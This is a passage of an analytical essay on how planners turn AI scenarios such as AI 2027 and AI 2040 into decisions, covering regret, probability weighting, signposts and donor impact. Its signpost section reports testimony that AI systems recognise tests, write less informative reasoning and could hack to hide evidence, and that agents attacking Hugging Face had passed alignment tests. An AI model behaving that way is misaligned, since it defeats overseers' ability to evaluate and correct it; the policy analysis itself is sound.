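Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic no longer believes it can build AI safely. Working through scenarios can make a conditional plan like this more definite. Planners get from scenarios to decisions in roughly four ways. They can look for an option that works acceptably in every scenario, weight the scenarios by probability and value, tie actions to signposts, or concentrate on the scenarios where their own effort matters most. The same scenarios can support different decisions depending on the approach.

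### Options that work in every scenario

A robust strategy gives an acceptable result in every scenario, even if it isn't the best choice in any of them. It suits planners who cannot agree on probabilities and could not accept the worst outcome. One version compares regrets, meaning how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for that scenario. Suppose again that training data-centre inspectors costs a government 1 and saves it 10 in Diplomacy and Arms Race, two of the five European scenarios.

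| Choice | Regret in Plateau, Big AI and Take-off | Regret in Diplomacy and Arms Race | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train inspectors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do not train them | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A government that wants to minimize its largest regret will train the inspectors, and it can decide this without probabilities. But it would make the same choice even if Diplomacy and Arms Race had a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. Anyone who can add a far-fetched disaster to the set can therefore influence how the government spends its budget. Leaving out the harsh scenarios has the opposite effect, since almost any policy works in mild ones.

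Fist and colleagues apply a similar idea in their low-regret recommendations. One is that frontier companies should publish how far they have automated their own research, which would help governments respond and help outside researchers work on alignment and security. Publishing would have little downside if progress stalled and could matter a great deal before an intelligence explosion, but it would not by itself slow anyone down. A halt to training might, but it is not a low-regret measure, so a planner who insists on robustness may rule out the strongest response to the worst scenario.

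A proposal can also look robust because it is vague. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) complains that most proposals for managing an intelligence explosion stay abstract so that they fit many possible futures. This makes them hard to compare, because nobody has worked out what they would require in even one of those futures. He wants a large set of competing scenarios, some predictive and some laying out plans.

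Convergence Analysis expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others. The planner then has to decide which group of scenarios is more likely.

### Weighting the scenarios

If planners have probabilities for the scenarios, they can multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. This works best when the stakes are moderate and someone can defend the probabilities at least roughly. Planners often need less precision than they expect. For example, the government with the inspectors only has to know whether Diplomacy and Arms Race together have more than a 10 per cent chance. Convergence Analysis recommends using scenarios to find the right questions to forecast, and this is one such question.

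Scenario planners traditionally resist weighting scenarios by likelihood. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) follows a common practice of treating all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible, which does not mean they are equally likely.

People who agree on the probabilities may still disagree about what to do. For example, Sarma and colleagues say a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. The researchers also think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a forecast seldom shows what a decision would change. An official who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance still doesn't know whether a new law would lower it to 10 per cent or only to 19. The researchers recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how much a particular investment or treaty would change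 the risk.

In the Arms Race scenario, the United States refuses a pause partly for lack of verification. Training inspectors would therefore make an agreement more likely as well as more useful. A planner who fixed the probabilities before looking at the options would miss the first benefit.

Weighting scenarios by probability is least reliable when a scenario is very unlikely but would cause an enormous loss. If the loss from a catastrophe would be a million times the expense of the policy against it, the policy looks worthwhile at any probability above one in a million. But for an event without precedent, nobody can tell one in a million from one in a hundred million.

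### Waiting for a signpost

A planner who cannot tell which scenario is coming can prepare now and leave the major decision for later. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* takes this approach to slowing AI down. It finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says it is much less clear how far this would speed up AI or what risks it would pose. It still supports some preparation, because the risks could be serious and because a frightened public might otherwise push through badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

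Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will cause a loss of 100, and that a slowdown would prevent it but cause a loss of 20. Slowing down now is not worthwhile, because it means losing 20 to avoid an expected loss of 10. If preparing causes a loss of 1 and lets the government slow down only after a reliable warning, the government loses 3 on average (1 plus a tenth of 20) and still avoids the expected loss of 10, for a net gain of 7.

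That gain depends on how reliable the warning is. If the government notices the danger in time in only half of the dangerous cases, the gain falls to 3. If it also slows down by mistake in a fifth of the harmless cases, the false alarms lower the average result by 3.6, which is more than the gain, so it would have done better not to try.

The right signpost also depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues would let changes to workforce policy wait until job losses appear, but would base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do. They suggest watching several imperfect indicators at once and checking them more often than once a year if AI could transform society in the late 2020s.

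A signpost is useless if the response takes longer than the time left. Sarma and colleagues' example of a signpost, multi-week software projects, was not far off by the autumn of 2026. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee that AI agents could complete tasks that take human experts days (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). If the length of these tasks doubled every 4.5 months, as on one of the curves behind AI 2027, going from three days of work to three weeks would take about ten months. An agency that needed two years to train inspectors would have to start long before the signpost appeared.

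Signposts for misalignment may be becoming less reliable. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives three reasons. AI systems increasingly know when people are testing them, so their behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Their written reasoning is becoming less informative. They are also getting very good at hacking, which could help them hide evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently gone through some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests, so a company that had promised to stop when its model failed such a test would have carried on.

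### Where one's own effort counts

A research group or a donor with a small budget can ask where its effort would change the result most. Greenblatt reasons this way when he directs most people to his Plans C and D. This suits governments less well, because they have to deal with whichever scenario occurs.

Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, for example, puts the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover at 72 per cent under AI 2040's Plan A and 25 per cent under Plan D, the race. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would add 0.47 points to the overall chance of avoiding a takeover. If Plan D has a 37.5 per cent chance of happening, the middle of AI 2040's range, raising the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D by about 1.25 points would add the same amount.

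The better choice also depends on cost. Suppose safety research can make Plan D one point safer for $20 million (an invented figure). The last column shows the most a campaign could spend per point of probability moved and still do as much good per dollar as the research.

| Chance of Plan D | Whose estimate | Safety gain in Plan D that matches moving one point | Break-even price of moving one point |
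|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Lifland | 1.88 points | $37.6 million |
| 28% | Greenblatt | 1.68 points | $33.6 million |
| 30% | Kokotajlo and Dean | 1.57 points | $31.3 million |
| 37.5% | Middle of the range | 1.25 points | $25.1 million |
| 50% | Larsen | 0.94 points | $18.8 million |

If a campaign could move one percentage point of probability for $30 million, a donor who accepted Lifland's odds should fund the campaign, and one who accepted Larsen's should fund research. The better choice changes when the chance of Plan D passes about 31 per cent, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely.

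The table combines Lifland's view of how dangerous each plan is with other people's estimates of how likely each plan is. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt think Plan D is about equally likely, but they give it very different chances of avoiding a takeover (10 and 55 per cent respectively). The authors' range for Plan A is 70 to 81 per cent. On Kokotajlo's figures, research would have to raise Plan D's chance of avoiding a takeover by 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points to do as much good as shifting one point of probability from Plan D to Plan A. On Greenblatt's figures, it would have to raise it by only 0.5 to 0.9 points. Their disagreement about how dangerous a race would be therefore affects this comparison far more than their disagreement about its likelihood.

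The calculation probably overstates the campaign's value. A government already planning to regulate AI at home is easier to persuade to seek a treaty than one that wants to race. If the campaign moves probability from Plan C+, where Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 45 per cent, each percentage point moved adds only 0.27 points to the overall chance of avoiding one. Safety research could also help under plans other than D. Both considerations favour research, although further improvements would get harder as researchers used up the easy ones.

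Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures. His preference for Plan A depends on them much less than a donor's decision about how to divide a budget does.

People who follow this approach can also misjudge their own influence. A campaigner who has never changed a government's mind may still estimate a low price per point. A scenario stops being neglected if every donor moves to it. And a group that ignores the scenarios in which it has no influence will not look for ways to gain influence in them.

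### Why a detailed story feels likely

All these approaches rely on someone's sense of what is plausible, which a good story can distort. If a story has ten steps, and each is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance of the whole story is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 per cent. Adding a step can only lower that chance, yet it often makes the story feel more likely, because it explains why the next thing happens.

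The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1982 with participants at a forecasting congress, many of whom were professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland that year and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, even though that combination cannot occur without a suspension of relations.

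Kahneman and Tversky described the simulation heuristic, the habit of judging an event's probability by how easily one can imagine it. The AI Futures Project admits that its method carries this risk, since an author who has written one future in detail can picture it more easily than futures nobody has written. The author may also grow more confident while still confused about parts of the story they glossed over. The team relies on outside reviewers to find those parts, and thinks that writing a scenario still clears up more confusion than arguing in the abstract.

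A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by dividing a danger into ten steps and concluding that it is remote. If that route has a 35 per cent chance of happening, and events that leave it still have a 30 per cent chance of reaching the same outcome another way, the total chance is about 55 per cent. The very low probability of AI 2027's exact plot is therefore a weak argument against the risk of an AI takeover.

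### Experiments on scenario planning

The management scholar Paul Schoemaker thought planners could use one of these biases to counter another. People who are too sure of the future they expect may take a different one more seriously when they read a vivid story about it. In experiments he published in 1993, business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. That is an improvement if their earlier ranges were too narrow, as people's ranges usually are.

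Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) tested whether scenario planning protects people from framing, in which the wording of a choice affects the decision. For example, patients are more willing to accept an operation when told that 90 per cent survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. In their experiment, scenario planning reduced the effect of framing and improved the study's measure of decision quality.

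Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied experts rather than students, and asked them to judge long-range investments in their own field, transport. After working with a scenario, the experts judged an investment more favourably if it would be useful in that scenario and less favourably if it would not. Using several scenarios had no consistent effect on their confidence, but it did move them towards more flexible investments.

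The results on confidence differ, perhaps because experts hold firmer opinions than students, or because the two studies measured different things. A person can widen a range without feeling less sure of a judgement. The preference for flexibility is the most relevant result for AI policy, because a government that keeps its options open can respond to signposts. But all three studies measured judgements made during or soon after an exercise, so they do not show whether an organisation that plans with scenarios does better ten years later.

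In a 2023 review of reviews in *Futures*, Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette found that authors define and classify scenario planning in different ways, which makes it difficult to say which kind works. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence that the method counters tunnel vision and anchoring is mixed. They also point out that a workshop usually produces only three to five stories and that few organisations can afford to repeat it whenever conditions change.

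Abdelwahed and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates scenarios from a description of the actors and the events that could occur. In one test, it started from the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Its scenarios put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that had actually gone to war by the start of 2026. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about once in 45 tries. But the test was published in 2026, when the outcomes were known, so it is much weaker evidence than a forecast from 2021 would have been.

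They also tested shipping disruptions. The scenarios for the Suez Canal included its blockage in March 2021 and the later diversion of container ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024, which a manufacturer would have most wanted to know about. The program's main advantage is probably that planners can run it again every month, which would help in a field that changes as fast as AI.

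Sarma and colleagues find similar gaps in AI forecasting. Too few forecasts have come due to tell how well calibrated the forecasters are. AI systems soon reach the top scores on the tests that forecasters use to track progress, and sometimes the test questions have leaked into the training data. No independent reviewers routinely check the influential models of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues want critics to challenge the assumptions of those models, as critics do in climate science, and want forecasters to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. They would also bring in historians of technology and cognitive scientists, because most forecasters come from a narrow range of disciplines.

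### Attention and changed decisions

Rodriguez and Cox say AI 2027 reached an audience of millions, including Vice President JD Vance, and Semafor says it drew attention in technology and politics around the world. But Vance's administration rejected a slowdown in September 2026. A reader can find a scenario alarming and carry on as before, or draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, someone who finishes AI 2027 worried mainly about China stealing the model might decide to race harder.

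Contact with officials is also weak evidence that a scenario influenced them, since they may have influenced the scenario. The AI Futures Project says that discussions with policymakers and national security experts informed AI 2040, and that may have been the main effect of the contact.

On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee about rogue AI. His spoken statement mentioned neither AI 2027 nor AI 2040, though it drew on the same ideas. He told the senators that if companies automated AI research, people would go from managing AI employees to sitting on the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs. He asked for more transparency, and complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on its premises. He also said people could tell whether companies were really slowing down by checking whether progress towards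 automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI fell below its current trend.

A real event prompted the hearing. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the attack on Hugging Face dominated the discussion and that Sam Altman had declined an invitation to appear. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead, the same question that divides the committee in AI 2027.

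The chairman, Josh Hawley, mainly wanted to make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Kokotajlo's organisation doubts that liability would restrain a company in a close race, so Hawley's position is not evidence that the scenario persuaded him. Krishnan reports that several senators supported more public reporting of AI incidents, as Painter had urged, and that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

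Five days later Kokotajlo repeated his call for transparency and a slower pace to the New York City Council. dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) reports that senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath at the same hearing. Their testimony put the companies' answers on record, but a city council has little power over how fast the companies train their models.

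To show that a scenario changed a decision, a researcher would need to know what the decision-maker intended beforehand and rule out other causes. Few officials write down their intentions, and in 2026 there were other strong causes, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Scenarios may have helped Amodei and others interpret the attack, but the companies might have acted much the same without the scenarios.

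An agency could test this fairly cheaply. It could ask 40 officials to divide a fixed budget among possible preparations for advanced AI, give half of them a scenario exercise and the other half an ordinary briefing, and then ask them all to divide the budget again. A difference between the two groups would show that the exercise had changed officials' priorities. The agency could then check the following year's budget to see whether officials had acted on those changes.
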